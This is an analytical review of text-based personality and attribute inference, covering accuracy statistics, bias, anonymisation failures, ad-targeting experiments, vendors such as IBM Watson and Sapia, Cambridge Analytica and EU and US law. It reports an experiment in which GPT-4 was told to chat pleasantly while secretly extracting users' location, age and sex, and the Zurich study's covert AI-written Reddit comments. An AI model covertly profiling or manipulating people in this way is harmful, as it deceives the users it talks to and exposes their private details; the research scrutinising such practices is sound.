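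Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, compared GPT-3.5's personality ratings with those of close acquaintances and strangers. The 155 Czech participants matched the population in gender, age and education. Each participant filled in a 44-item questionnaire and wrote four letters of about 190 words: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint about housing and an apology. Someone close to each participant filled in the same questionnaire about them. Two raters without psychology degrees learned about the Big Five and scored each letter, and GPT-3.5 then did the same task in Czech.

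The table shows the typical distance from self-reports (root mean squared error). The scale runs from 0 to 4, or from 0 to 2 for conscientiousness and openness. The first column gives the error from predicting the group's average self-report for everyone, which equals the standard deviation of the self-reports. The last column gives the error of GPT-3.5 with its most accurate prompt.

| Trait | Group average for all | Partner | Rater A | Rater B | GPT-3.5 |
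|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.03 | 0.87 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Agreeableness | 0.82 | 1.03 | 1.26 | 1.35 | 0.94 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Neuroticism | 0.99 | 1.11 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Openness | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

GPT-3.5 came closer than both raters on every trait except conscientiousness, where rater B did slightly better. Di Cursi and colleagues describe the study as a test of GPT-4 in which the human raters did better, but the original doesn't support that.

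Still, GPT-3.5's advantage over the raters means little. Giving everyone the group average would have beaten it on all five traits, and would have beaten even the partners on every trait but extraversion. The reason is that

error² = (difference between the averages)² + s² + t² − 2·r·s·t

where s is the standard deviation of the self-reports, t is that of the predictions, and r is the correlation between them. If r is close to zero, any spread in the predictions only adds to the error, so cautious guesses near the middle do best. GPT-3.5 gave nearly everyone a similar score. With one prompt it recognised 227 of the 260 letters by people high on extraversion and none of the 168 by people low on it.

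Partners' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.70 for extraversion, 0.42 for neuroticism and openness, 0.29 for conscientiousness and 0.20 for agreeableness. Over all the letters, neither the raters' nor GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with self-reports above 0.16 on any trait. The partners had known the people they rated for years, while the raters and GPT-3.5 judged from a few invented scenarios.

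GPT-3.5's agreeableness scores correlated with self-reports at 0.21 to 0.28 for the complaint letters, depending on the prompt, and at close to zero for the job applications. A complaint gives people an opportunity to be rude that an application does not. The conscientiousness correlations were highest for the holiday letters (0.25 to 0.33), which is harder to explain. The team tested 80 combinations of trait, letter and prompt, so a few of the correlations probably arose by chance.

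### Predicting outcomes beyond the questionnaire

A text-based score that agreed poorly with questionnaires would still be useful if it predicted something about people's lives that questionnaires miss. Park and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on 14 outside measures, including friends' ratings, recent illness and political views. In 60 of the 70 trait-measure pairs, both scores correlated with the measure in the same direction, but the questionnaire's correlation was usually stronger.

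They did not report how well the two scores predict these measures together. The formula for combining two predictors gives an estimate:

| Measure | Trait | Questionnaire | Text | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Facebook friends | Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Liberal political views | Openness | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Life satisfaction | Neuroticism | −0.46 | −0.19 | 0.46 |
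| Impulsiveness | Conscientiousness | −0.43 | −0.10 | 0.43 |

Text explains additional variation only in the number of friends, where the share explained rises from about 3% to 6%. This is the measure most closely tied to Facebook, so the gain may reflect how people use the site. The comparison favours the questionnaire in the last two rows because life satisfaction and impulsiveness are also measured by questionnaire, so a person's answering habits affect both sets of answers.

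Kulkarni and colleagues found a much stronger result, though for five language-based traits of their own rather than Big Five scores. These traits predicted income with a correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.04 for the questionnaire's Big Five. For IQ, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.18. The questionnaire did better on life satisfaction (0.49 against 0.17), depression (0.41 against 0.29) and number of friends (0.18 against 0.13).

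Age probably explains much of the language-based traits' advantage in predicting income. One of the five traits captures the way teenagers write, and teenagers earn little. Age and gender alone predicted income with a correlation of 0.28, and adding the language-based traits raised it to 0.375, which increased the share of variation explained from 8% to 14%. Text therefore contains information about income beyond age and gender, but that information could reflect education or occupation as easily as temperament.

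Another difficulty arises when a study predicts a trait and an outcome from the same text. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between personality and sleep*, trained one model to estimate the Big Five from posts on the Chinese site Weibo and others to detect sleep problems. Across 15,251 users, higher estimated neuroticism was associated with more detected sleep problems. However, a post like "too anxious to sleep again" can raise the neuroticism score and also count as a sleep problem, so the two would correlate even if the trait model detected only complaints. The team's survey of 336 users gives better support for the link because it measured both traits and sleep quality with questionnaires.

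Low and colleagues used a sounder design in a study of crisis counselling. They used the early part of each conversation to predict whether it would end with an emergency intervention, which happens later and outside the text.

### Learning a setting instead of a trait

Models can also learn the circumstances in which people wrote. For example, the fine-tuned model mentioned above treated "sorority" and "college" as signs of extraversion. Saeteros and colleagues also found that "homework" and "assignment" counted towards conscientiousness, and they thought the college words reflected who the participants were. Joining a sorority may well indicate sociability among women at an American university, but it can't help predict the extraversion of male students, who usually can't join one. "Boyfriend" was also slightly more common in essays by students high on extraversion or neuroticism, although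 that difference could be due to chance. A model that used the word would partly be detecting gender.

The word "class" shows how fragile such cues are. It was more common in essays by students low on openness, yet it was among the five words that contributed most to predictions of high openness. Both results can be true because BERT reads the word in context and the second analysis covered only correct predictions. The pattern is unlikely to carry over to people who don't attend classes.

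Most researchers test a model on the same kinds of people and texts it learned from, so their results don't show whether it works on others. Park and colleagues warn that their model may not work even on other Facebook writing, such as private messages, and would need further validation. Cao and colleagues trained their trait model on 336 people, 257 of them women, with an average age of 24, and then applied it to thousands of users who had taken no questionnaire. Prompting a general-purpose model avoids training on one group, but Di Cursi and colleagues found no setup that was reliable across essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments.

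Language and nationality can also affect the scores. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed the effects of age and gender, one of the new traits consisted of words typical of Indian users, such as "india" and "world-cup", even though the team had excluded people who said they lived outside the United States. A model trained on trait labels could use the same words to predict a trait if the Indian users in its training data happened to score high or low on it.

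Such a bias can appear in Big Five scores when people differ in their politics. Among 756 of Park's test users, those who described themselves as more liberal got lower text-based scores for agreeableness (a correlation of −0.19), but self-reported agreeableness was almost unrelated to political views (−0.01). Differences in swearing, or more religious language among conservatives, could explain this.

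The evidence on gender is stronger. In Peters and Matz's Facebook study, GPT-4 exaggerated how much more agreeable women were than men, from about 0.15 standard deviations in the self-reports to about 0.9. If a company picked the most agreeable fifth of a pool with equal numbers of women and men, and both groups' scores followed bell curves, about 55% of those chosen would be women with the self-reported gap and 79% with GPT-4's gap.

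None of these studies measured errors by dialect. Swear words are among the strongest signs of low agreeableness, so models could underestimate the agreeableness of people in communities where friends swear without hostility. Sentiment lexicons carry the same risk because they give a word one score whoever uses it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare speakers of different dialects who have the same questionnaire scores.

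### Could text capture what questionnaires miss?

Supporters of text-based assessment reply that self-reports are a flawed standard. Zhu and colleagues note that self-reports are subject to response biases, and people also misremember or flatter themselves. In the Czech study, agreement between participants and the people closest to them was only 0.20 for agreeableness, so at least one side was often wrong. Low and colleagues add that rating scales leave out context, such as whether someone's sadness follows a funeral. They also cite evidence that language models can outperform rating scales even for people who have trouble describing their feelings.

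On this view, some of the disagreement between text and questionnaire is informative. Park's friend ratings allow a rough test. If text-based scores and friends' ratings agreed only because both resemble the self-report, they would correlate at about 0.12 (0.39 × 0.32, the product of their correlations with the self-report). The actual average was 0.24, and the correlation was higher than expected for every trait. The text-based scores and friends' ratings therefore share some information that the questionnaire did not capture.

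This result has two less interesting explanations. Many users had answered only 20 items, and a longer questionnaire might have recorded the same information. The friends could also see the status updates that the model scored. If the friends and the model both judged a user disagreeable from the same angry posts, their agreement shows only that the posts were angry.

A better test would first subtract from each text-based score the part that the questionnaire predicts. If the remainder is error, it should be unrelated to anything else about the person, but if it reflects the trait, it should predict how colleagues who have never read the posts describe the person, or later events that someone else recorded. This should hold among people of the same age, gender and occupation, because a model that has only recognised that someone is a student or a teenager can also predict income. The remainder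 from a person's Facebook posts should also agree with the remainder from their emails or speech. This last check matters because *From direct scoring to cue integration* (2026) warns that a model can find patterns that correlate with the labels for reasons unrelated to the trait.

Such a study would have to be large. In Park's data, the correlation between text and friends' ratings falls to about 0.13 after controlling for self-reports. A study needs roughly 460 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size, and would need thousands to check it separately in several age groups, dialects and platforms.

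## Experiments on privacy and persuasion

An advertiser who scores ten million people can profit from inaccurate scores, whereas a psychologist assessing one person needs an accurate one. The advertiser also doesn't have to ask anyone to fill in a questionnaire. The effect on the people being profiled depends on how much others can learn about them without their knowledge, and how much this helps others influence them.

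### What Facebook likes gave away

Much of the concern goes back to Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used Facebook likes rather than text, from 58,466 American volunteers on the myPersonality application who had each liked 170 pages on average. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages, compressed each row to 100 numbers that capture which likes tend to go together, and fitted ordinary regressions to those numbers.

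Given one user from each group, the model ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time for African American and white users, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and straight men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. Personality was harder to predict, with predictions correlating with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other traits. The team noted that 0.43 is close to the 0.50 correlation between two sittings of the openness questionnaire, but the two figures are close partly because the 20-item questionnaire was unreliable.

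The volunteers could not have protected their privacy by avoiding revealing pages. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the team labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages such as "Britney Spears", which are only slightly informative. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the connection is not obvious.

Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were labelled gay, so the 88% figure doesn't mean that the model could pick out gay men with 88% accuracy. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and someone flags the 4.3% of men with the highest scores, about six in ten of the flagged men will be straight. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions, right or wrong, could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or even life.

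### Personal facts in ordinary posts

A general-purpose language model can infer personal attributes without the tens of thousands of labelled volunteers that Kosinski's team needed. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, sex, income and occupation. In one of their illustrations, GPT-4 inferred that a writer lived in Melbourne from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make there.

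GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels. Its accuracy was 86% on location and lowest on income, at 62.5%. The team estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human profilers and took 1/240 of the time.

Most personality research relies on self-reports, but the researchers inferred these labels by reading the comments, with the help of search engines and the names of the forums. Although they took most comments from forums likely to contain personal details, they assigned only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on the attributes they could determine. It is weak evidence of GPT-4's accuracy on the other attributes, for which the comments may contain no clues.

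An operator could also instruct a chatbot to draw personal information out of users. Staab and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4 to chat pleasantly while secretly working out the user's home, age and sex. Another copy played the users and was told not to reveal these facts. The first copy got 59% of them right. No real people took part, but similar hidden instructions worked on real people in the experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz.

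### Why deleting names does not stop inference

The usual protection is to remove names, places, dates and numbers before sharing a text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments through a commercial tool that replaces these with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. For the attributes that human readers had found easiest, typically because the writer had stated them, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. For the hardest ones it fell only from 69% to 62%, though this group is tiny. A tool that looks for place names leaves in phrases such as "hook turn", which can still hint at a location.

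Weak cues also accumulate. Suppose each message in a long history contains a cue that is 1.1 times as common among people from one country as among people from another. One such cue is very weak evidence, but if the cues are independent, twenty of them multiply the odds by 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7, which gives an 87% probability if the two countries were equally likely at the start. Real cues overlap, as emotion words do, so the odds grow more slowly. Deleting the sentence "I'm from Brazil" removes one very strong cue and leaves all the weak ones.

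Some of the cues are stylistic, and anonymisers do not remove them. The survey *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study of 71,000 blogs that inferred the writers' age and gender partly from function words, such as "the" and "of".

Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran the largest test on conversations with an assistant in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of all messages contained personal information, mostly about work, education, habits and moods. Of these, only 1.5% concerned age and 0.3% gender. The researchers removed every message in which a language model had detected an explicit statement about the writer's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters,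 to guess who the writer was.

They scored the guesses with F1, averaged over the groups and weighted by size. The score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For most users whose gender or country the model guessed correctly, the first 5% of their history was enough.

The country result overstates how much writing style alone reveals about a person's country. Many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, and the filter targeted statements about the person, so a message that only mentioned a city could have stayed in.

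The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as evidence that a user was male, fluent English as evidence that they were American, and up-to-date interests as evidence that they were young. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 users over 45, and it misclassified many Pakistani users as American or British. This kind of inference exposes personal details of people who fit the stereotypes and produces false profiles of those who don't.

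### Personality in chat histories

Personality is harder to infer from text than nationality. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people in the United States and Britain. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify users into three levels on each trait, and it did better than random guessing in several cases but not all.

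In the best-known result, accuracy for extraversion improved by 44% over the baseline on conversations about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative improvement, so if the baseline was one in three, the accuracy was about 48%. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a maximum accuracy of 61% for any trait. Results were good for agreeableness and emotional stability but poor for conscientiousness, and accuracy was higher for people with longer chat histories.

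The kind of conversation affects personality prediction as much as its length does. Guo, Hirai and colleagues (2024), in *Personality prediction from task-oriented and open-domain human–machine dialogues*, had some people book trains and hotels through a chatbot and others chat freely with one. BERT generally predicted personality better from the open chats. A request for a train to Cambridge after 21:00 reveals little about temperament. A model trained on one kind of dialogue also failed on the other.

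Desmarais writes that the ChatGPT study describes the risk to any individual as small but sees "major risks at large scale". Both can be true because a small risk to each person can still mean harm to many people in a large population.

### Choosing 1,000 people out of 10,000

Suppose a company wants to find the most neurotic tenth of 10,000 people. It uses software whose scores correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.30, about what GPT-4 achieved with Facebook posts, and both sets of scores follow bell curves. The company picks the 1,000 people with the highest predicted scores.

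Of the 1,000 people the software selects, about 216 are truly in the top tenth for neuroticism, while a random draw of 1,000 would have included 100. About 292 of those selected are less neurotic than the average person. The software also misses about 784 of the 1,000 people the company was looking for.

The group as a whole is still different from the population. The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and the average true score of the people picked is r times that, here 0.30 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations. The same calculation for other correlations from the zero-shot tests gives:

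| Correlation with the questionnaire | Truly in the top tenth, of 1,000 picked | Below average on the trait | Group's average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random draw) | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.12 (everyday chat with an assistant) | 141 | 416 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 (Facebook posts) | 216 | 292 | 0.53 |
| 0.44 (chatbot set to assess personality) | 289 | 200 | 0.77 |

The result in the third row would be useful to an advertiser who pays for each person reached. The same budget would reach more than twice as many of the intended people, and each mistake would waste one advert. With ten million people, the advertiser would reach 216,000 of the most neurotic instead of 100,000. An employer who rejected the same 1,000 people as too neurotic would mislabel 784 of them, and the harm would fall on those applicants.

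Finding these people is only useful to the advertiser if they respond differently to a message written for them.

### Adverts matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) tested ads targeted by personality on 3.7 million Facebook users in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Facebook did not let advertisers target personality directly, so the team used likes instead. From the myPersonality data they chose ten pages whose fans were unusually introverted, such as "Stargate" and "Computers", and ten whose fans were unusually extraverted, such as "Making People Laugh". They did the same for openness. They therefore inferred each user's personality from a single like, not from anything the user had written.

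In the first experiment, a beauty retailer showed women an advert designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women who saw the advert that matched their group were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, but no more likely to click. The experiment reached 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. The absolute effect is tiny, with 151 purchases per million women for matched adverts and 98 for mismatched ones, or about one extra sale for every 19,000 women.

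In the second experiment, matched adverts for a crossword app got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installations. The third experiment promoted a puzzle game to an introverted audience. A relaxing message written for introverts got about 1.15 times as many installations as the company's usual energetic one.

The ratios from the first two experiments compare a matched advert with a mismatched one. An advertiser would more likely ask whether matching beats sending everyone the better of the two. The team's counts allow a rough answer, if both audiences are equally large:

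| Product | Matched adverts | Best single advert for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, purchases per million people | 151 | 136 |
| Crossword app, installations per thousand people | 7.2 | 7.5 |

Sales at the beauty retailer were about 11% higher when adverts matched the audience's personality, a difference that could be due to chance. Matching did not help with the crossword app, where the advert for conventional people did better with both the conventional and the open-minded audiences. The advertiser would have had to test both adverts to discover this, but such tests are routine.

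### Who actually saw the adverts

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher randomly assigns messages to participants. On Facebook, the researcher chooses an audience, but Facebook's software chooses which members see the advert, favouring those predicted to respond. *The A-B Test Deception* calls this divergent delivery, because each advert reaches a different mix of users.

This can make two equally persuasive adverts sell at different rates. Suppose keen shoppers buy at a rate of 500 per million and everyone else at 50 per million. If Facebook's software shows one advert to a group with 20% keen shoppers and the other to a group with 10%, the first will get 140 purchases per million and the second 95. The ratio is 1.47, close to the one in the first experiment, although the wording had no effect.

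Eckles and colleagues raised this objection to the 2017 experiments. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general but argued that they are very unlikely to explain these results. The sales pattern at the beauty retailer partly supports them. Each advert sold more to the audience it matched, whereas if the software had simply found better customers for one advert, that advert should have sold more to both audiences. To produce the observed pattern, the software would have had to find keener shoppers for each advert within its matching audience. That is possible, and only random assignment of individuals could rule it out.

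The problem matters less to companies than to scientists. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) advises that advertisers can keep using the platforms' tests to find out which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. Those tests measure the combined effect of the advert and the delivery software, which is what the advertiser pays for. They don't show that people respond to messages that fit their personality.

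### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate advert for every type of person used to take a lot of work. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 write iPhone adverts from prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants saw adverts written for opposite ends of a trait side by side, marked on a scale which they found more effective, and then filled in a personality questionnaire.

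The table shows how strongly each trait predicted a preference for the matching advert, as the change in standard deviations for each standard deviation of the trait:

| Trait | First sample (120 people) | Second sample (471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 |

The effects shrank in the larger sample, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study. The team left out neuroticism because they expected an advert written for calm people to also appeal to anxious people. Neuroticism has the clearest link to emotion words, so a sentiment-based system would get the least use out of its best-supported signal.

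The experiment took people's traits from a questionnaire and measured which advert they said was more effective, not what they bought. A company that infers traits from text would get a weaker effect. The questionnaire predicts preferences at about 0.22, the average for the three traits that worked in the second sample. If the inferred score correlates with the questionnaire at 0.30, it predicts preferences at 0.30 × 0.22 ≈ 0.07. If the two adverts are equally popular overall, the company would then pick the one a person prefers about 52% of the time.

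Other experiments compared tailored messages with good general ones, and the results are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This matters when traits are predicted from text, because software with a correlation of 0.30 puts about 40% of people on the wrong side of the median. If a correct match gains an amount g over a generic message and a wrong one loses an amount l, the average gain is 0.6g − 0.4l, which is negative once l exceeds 1.5g.

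*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by human copywriters. When both wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, participants chose the AI's adverts 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general techniques such as appeals to authority or popularity, the AI's share rose to 59.1%. The AI had its advantage in the experiment where it needed no information about the reader, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

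Meguellati and colleagues also review earlier work on political messages. They report that in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model had demographic facts about the people it debated and out-argued them in about two thirds of the debates. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, messages from GPT-3 changed people's attitudes, but customised messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. Neither result concerns inferred Big Five scores.

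Many papers study AI persuasion, but there is much less evidence on personalised messages. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that large studies have found that microtargeting adds little value over strong generic prompts. It also describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change how much they donated.

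These results come mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-4. Current models write better, but that improves generic messages as well as tailored ones, so it is unclear whether the advantage of tailoring will grow. A small effect could still matter in a close election, or when someone aims gambling adverts at people prone to addiction, an example of misuse that Matz's team gave in 2017.

### Hiding the writer, and warning the reader

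Rewriting the whole text would be a stronger defence than deleting names. Staab and colleagues tested only ordinary anonymisers, but they suggested that language models could do this, since the models notice clues that those tools miss.

How much a rewrite changes the meaning of a text depends on what the writer wants to hide. Changing "hook turn" to "turn" hides that the writer is in Melbourne and barely affects a complaint about traffic. The evidence of personality is spread across thousands of words that each reveal very little, so hiding it would mean changing most of the text, including the feelings in it, which matter most in a message to a friend about a bad week. A rewrite can also add emotion, as one did to a forum post in the EmoPerso experiments.

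A partial rewrite would leave much of the advertiser's advantage. If it cut the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15, the 1,000 people picked in the example above would still include about 152 from the true top tenth, compared with 100 by chance. However, the profile of any one person would be close to a guess.

Another approach warns the recipient of a tailored message instead of changing the text. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* provided a basis for this with a model that links the texts people like to read to their personality. Software can then compare a user's profile with an incoming message and flag a suspiciously close match.

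*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested a pop-up warning on political messages and found that targeted messages kept their advantage. It describes an earlier experiment in which people learned about their own personality before they saw targeted adverts. They became better at spotting the adverts, but the researchers did not measure whether the adverts persuaded them any less. Matz and colleagues found that telling participants that an AI had written GPT-3's adverts for particular personalities did not significantly change the adverts' effect. A system that warns people about microtargeting also has to profile its users before it can protect them.

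## Deployed systems and the law on inferred personality

Since the mid-2010s, companies have been able to buy personality scoring instead of training their own models. Most vendors publish little about their products' accuracy. IBM was an exception, and outside researchers also tested its product.

### IBM Watson Personality Insights

Customers sent a text to IBM's service and received scores on the Big Five. The first version relied partly on LIWC word counts. Arnoux, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *25 Tweets to Know You*, describe the method that IBM offered later. They recruited 1,323 people through Twitter adverts. Each person filled in a 50-item questionnaire and shared at least 200 tweets. To score a text, the software:

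1. Replaces each word with 200 numbers from GloVe, an embedding of the same older kind as word2vec.
2. Averages the numbers over all the words, which discards their order.
3. Predicts each trait with a Gaussian process, which estimates a new person's score from the scores of training users with similar averages.

Predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.42 for neuroticism, 0.37 for openness, 0.33 for conscientiousness, 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.25 for extraversion. The average of 0.33 corresponds to about 61% accuracy on evenly split labels. The main advance was matching older methods with 25 tweets instead of 200, which made the service usable on ordinary accounts.

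IBM's documentation gave customers the average correlation of 0.33 and a mean absolute error of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people's scores are close together, so giving everyone the average score can produce an error about that small. In Arnoux and colleagues' sample, the standard deviation averaged 0.154 across the five traits. If scores follow a bell curve, giving everyone the average score produces a mean absolute error of 0.80 × 0.154 ≈ 0.123. A model with a correlation of 0.33 lowers that to 0.123 × √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 0.116, so both errors round to 0.12.

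Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, tested the service on a different kind of language. They paid online workers to record themselves talking for two to four minutes about something personal, such as a childhood memory. Three doctoral students rated each speaker's personality from the video. Google's software transcribed the recordings, and Watson scored 166 of the transcripts. Its scores had these correlations with the other two measures:

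| Trait | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Extraversion | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Neuroticism | −0.20 | −0.41 |

With so few transcripts, a correlation below about 0.15 can't be distinguished from zero. The average correlation with self-reports fell from 0.33 on tweets to 0.05, and the neuroticism scores ranked people in the wrong order. Watson's scores for neuroticism and conscientiousness correlated at 0.70, while the same people's self-reports correlated at −0.51. IBM had trained the model on tweets, and 70% of the people who wrote them were under 25. The video speakers weren't real job applicants, so an interview might give different results, but the study contains no evidence that an employer could have relied on the scores.

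Companies built products on IBM's Watson Personality Insights service. Audiense's *Personality Insights* describes a marketing tool that used Watson to divide audiences by personality so that advertisers could send each group matching messages. Qiita's *性格分析APIの「Personality Insights」が提供終了になるので代替APIを探してみた* (2021) quotes IBM Japan's notice that IBM would accept no new users from 1 December 2020 and end the service a year later. In *Watson PI Deprecated* (Jones, 2020), a customer asked about the decision on IBM's forum, and the reply called the product a "frozen service for several years" without mentioning accuracy.

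### Written interviews for job applicants

Sapia, an Australian company, sells online interviews in which applicants type answers to five to seven questions, such as how they felt after missing a deadline. Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke (2022), who all worked for Sapia, used these answers to predict personality in *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*.

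The study used HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty-humility to traits resembling the Big Five, although its "emotionality" differs somewhat from neuroticism. Sapia continued BERT's pre-training on three million interview answers, then fine-tuned the model on answers from 58,000 applicants who had also rated themselves on a questionnaire. To spare applicants a long form, each answered items for only two to six traits, so the number of people per trait ranged from 8,317 to 23,293.

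Predictions for the held-out tenth of the data correlated with self-ratings at 0.37 on average, ranging from 0.28 for agreeableness to 0.45 for openness. The average corresponds to about 62% accuracy on labels split evenly between high and low.

The language model contributed little to this result. Averaged GloVe embeddings, similar to those IBM used, reached 0.34 on the same data. An earlier Sapia study that used only word frequencies and topics averaged 0.39 on similar interviews. Dai and colleagues prefer the newer system because it processes each answer separately and can highlight the words that received the most attention.

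The questionnaire is also an awkward standard here because applicants want the job and have reason to rate themselves favorably. On a five-point scale, their average self-ratings were 4.31 for conscientiousness and 4.23 for honesty-humility. They also wrote their answers to get the job, so part of the correlation may come from how hard each applicant tried to make a good impression.

The study did not measure anyone's later job performance. The text's correlation with self-rated conscientiousness was 0.41. Suppose that trait correlates with job performance at 0.20. If the text predicts performance only through that trait, it would correlate with performance at 0.41 × 0.20 ≈ 0.08, which is almost no help in judging any one applicant.

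### Cambridge Analytica

The best-known case of personality profiling, that of Cambridge Analytica, relied on Facebook page likes and hardly any text. Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that worked for Republican campaigns in the United States. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had about 270,000 Facebook users take a personality survey through an app. The app also collected their page likes and those of their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people. Kogan's team used the survey answers and likes to predict the traits of friends who had never taken the survey, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done with volunteers.

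Regulators focused on how Cambridge Analytica got the data. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in December 2019 that the firm had deceived users by claiming that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information. Facebook separately agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty over its privacy practices.

The UK's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported to Parliament in October 2020 on the material that investigators had seized from Cambridge Analytica. The firm's methods were mostly well known and used common technology. Its models had some success on people in the training data, but the report judged that they were probably much less accurate on new people, as happens when a network memorises student essays. Staff had privately doubted the predictions while the firm advertised them. Denham also found that the firm had not worked on the Brexit referendum campaign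 beyond some early enquiries. Neither regulator tried to measure whether the firm's adverts changed anyone's vote, and the experiments on matched adverts suggest that any effect was small.

### Products and disputes since 2025

Humantic AI is one of the companies that took IBM's place. Its page *IBM Watson alternative* offers Big Five scores for any person or text. The service accepts a LinkedIn address, a CV or an email address as input, so a sales team can score someone who has never written to it. The page advertises the "highest accuracy in the category", but a vendor's own ranking is weak evidence.

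Recent disputes have concerned personal facts and interests more than Big Five scores. In April 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debating forum revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months. For some comments, a second model had first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. Reddit threatened legal action and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported almost the same success for personalised and generic comments.

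In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the content and adverts they see, though not in the EU or the UK. Meta describes this as learning about interests and says it excludes sensitive topics such as health and religion.

In January 2026 two job seekers in California sued Eightfold AI, which makes recruitment software. They argue that its applicant profiles are consumer reports, so applicants should be able to see and dispute them as they can a credit report. According to Reuters, the plaintiffs allege that the profiles include descriptions such as "introvert" and "team player". Eightfold says it relies on data that applicants share or its customers provide.

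### Which rules reach which profilers

The main European rules are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. In the United States, California's privacy law deals most directly with inferences. The table shows how these laws apply to a firm that scores public posts and sells the results, an employer that scores written interview answers, and a chatbot company that profiles users from their chats.

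| Rule | Firm scoring public posts | Employer scoring interview answers | Chatbot profiling its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, with extra limits on automatic rejection | Yes |
| AI Act, crime prediction ban | Only if it predicts offending, mainly for the police | Probably not | Probably not |
| AI Act, social scoring ban | If the score leads to unfair treatment in an unrelated setting | Only if the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate | If the score leads to unfair treatment elsewhere |
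| AI Act, emotion recognition ban | No | Not for text, but yes for voice or face | Not for text |
| AI Act, hiring rules | Only if it sells the scores for hiring | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Only if it is used for hiring |
| California privacy law | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes, above a size threshold |

### EU data protection law

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person", such as their performance at work, preferences or behaviour. Predicting someone's Big Five scores from their writing clearly fits this definition. The law also covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

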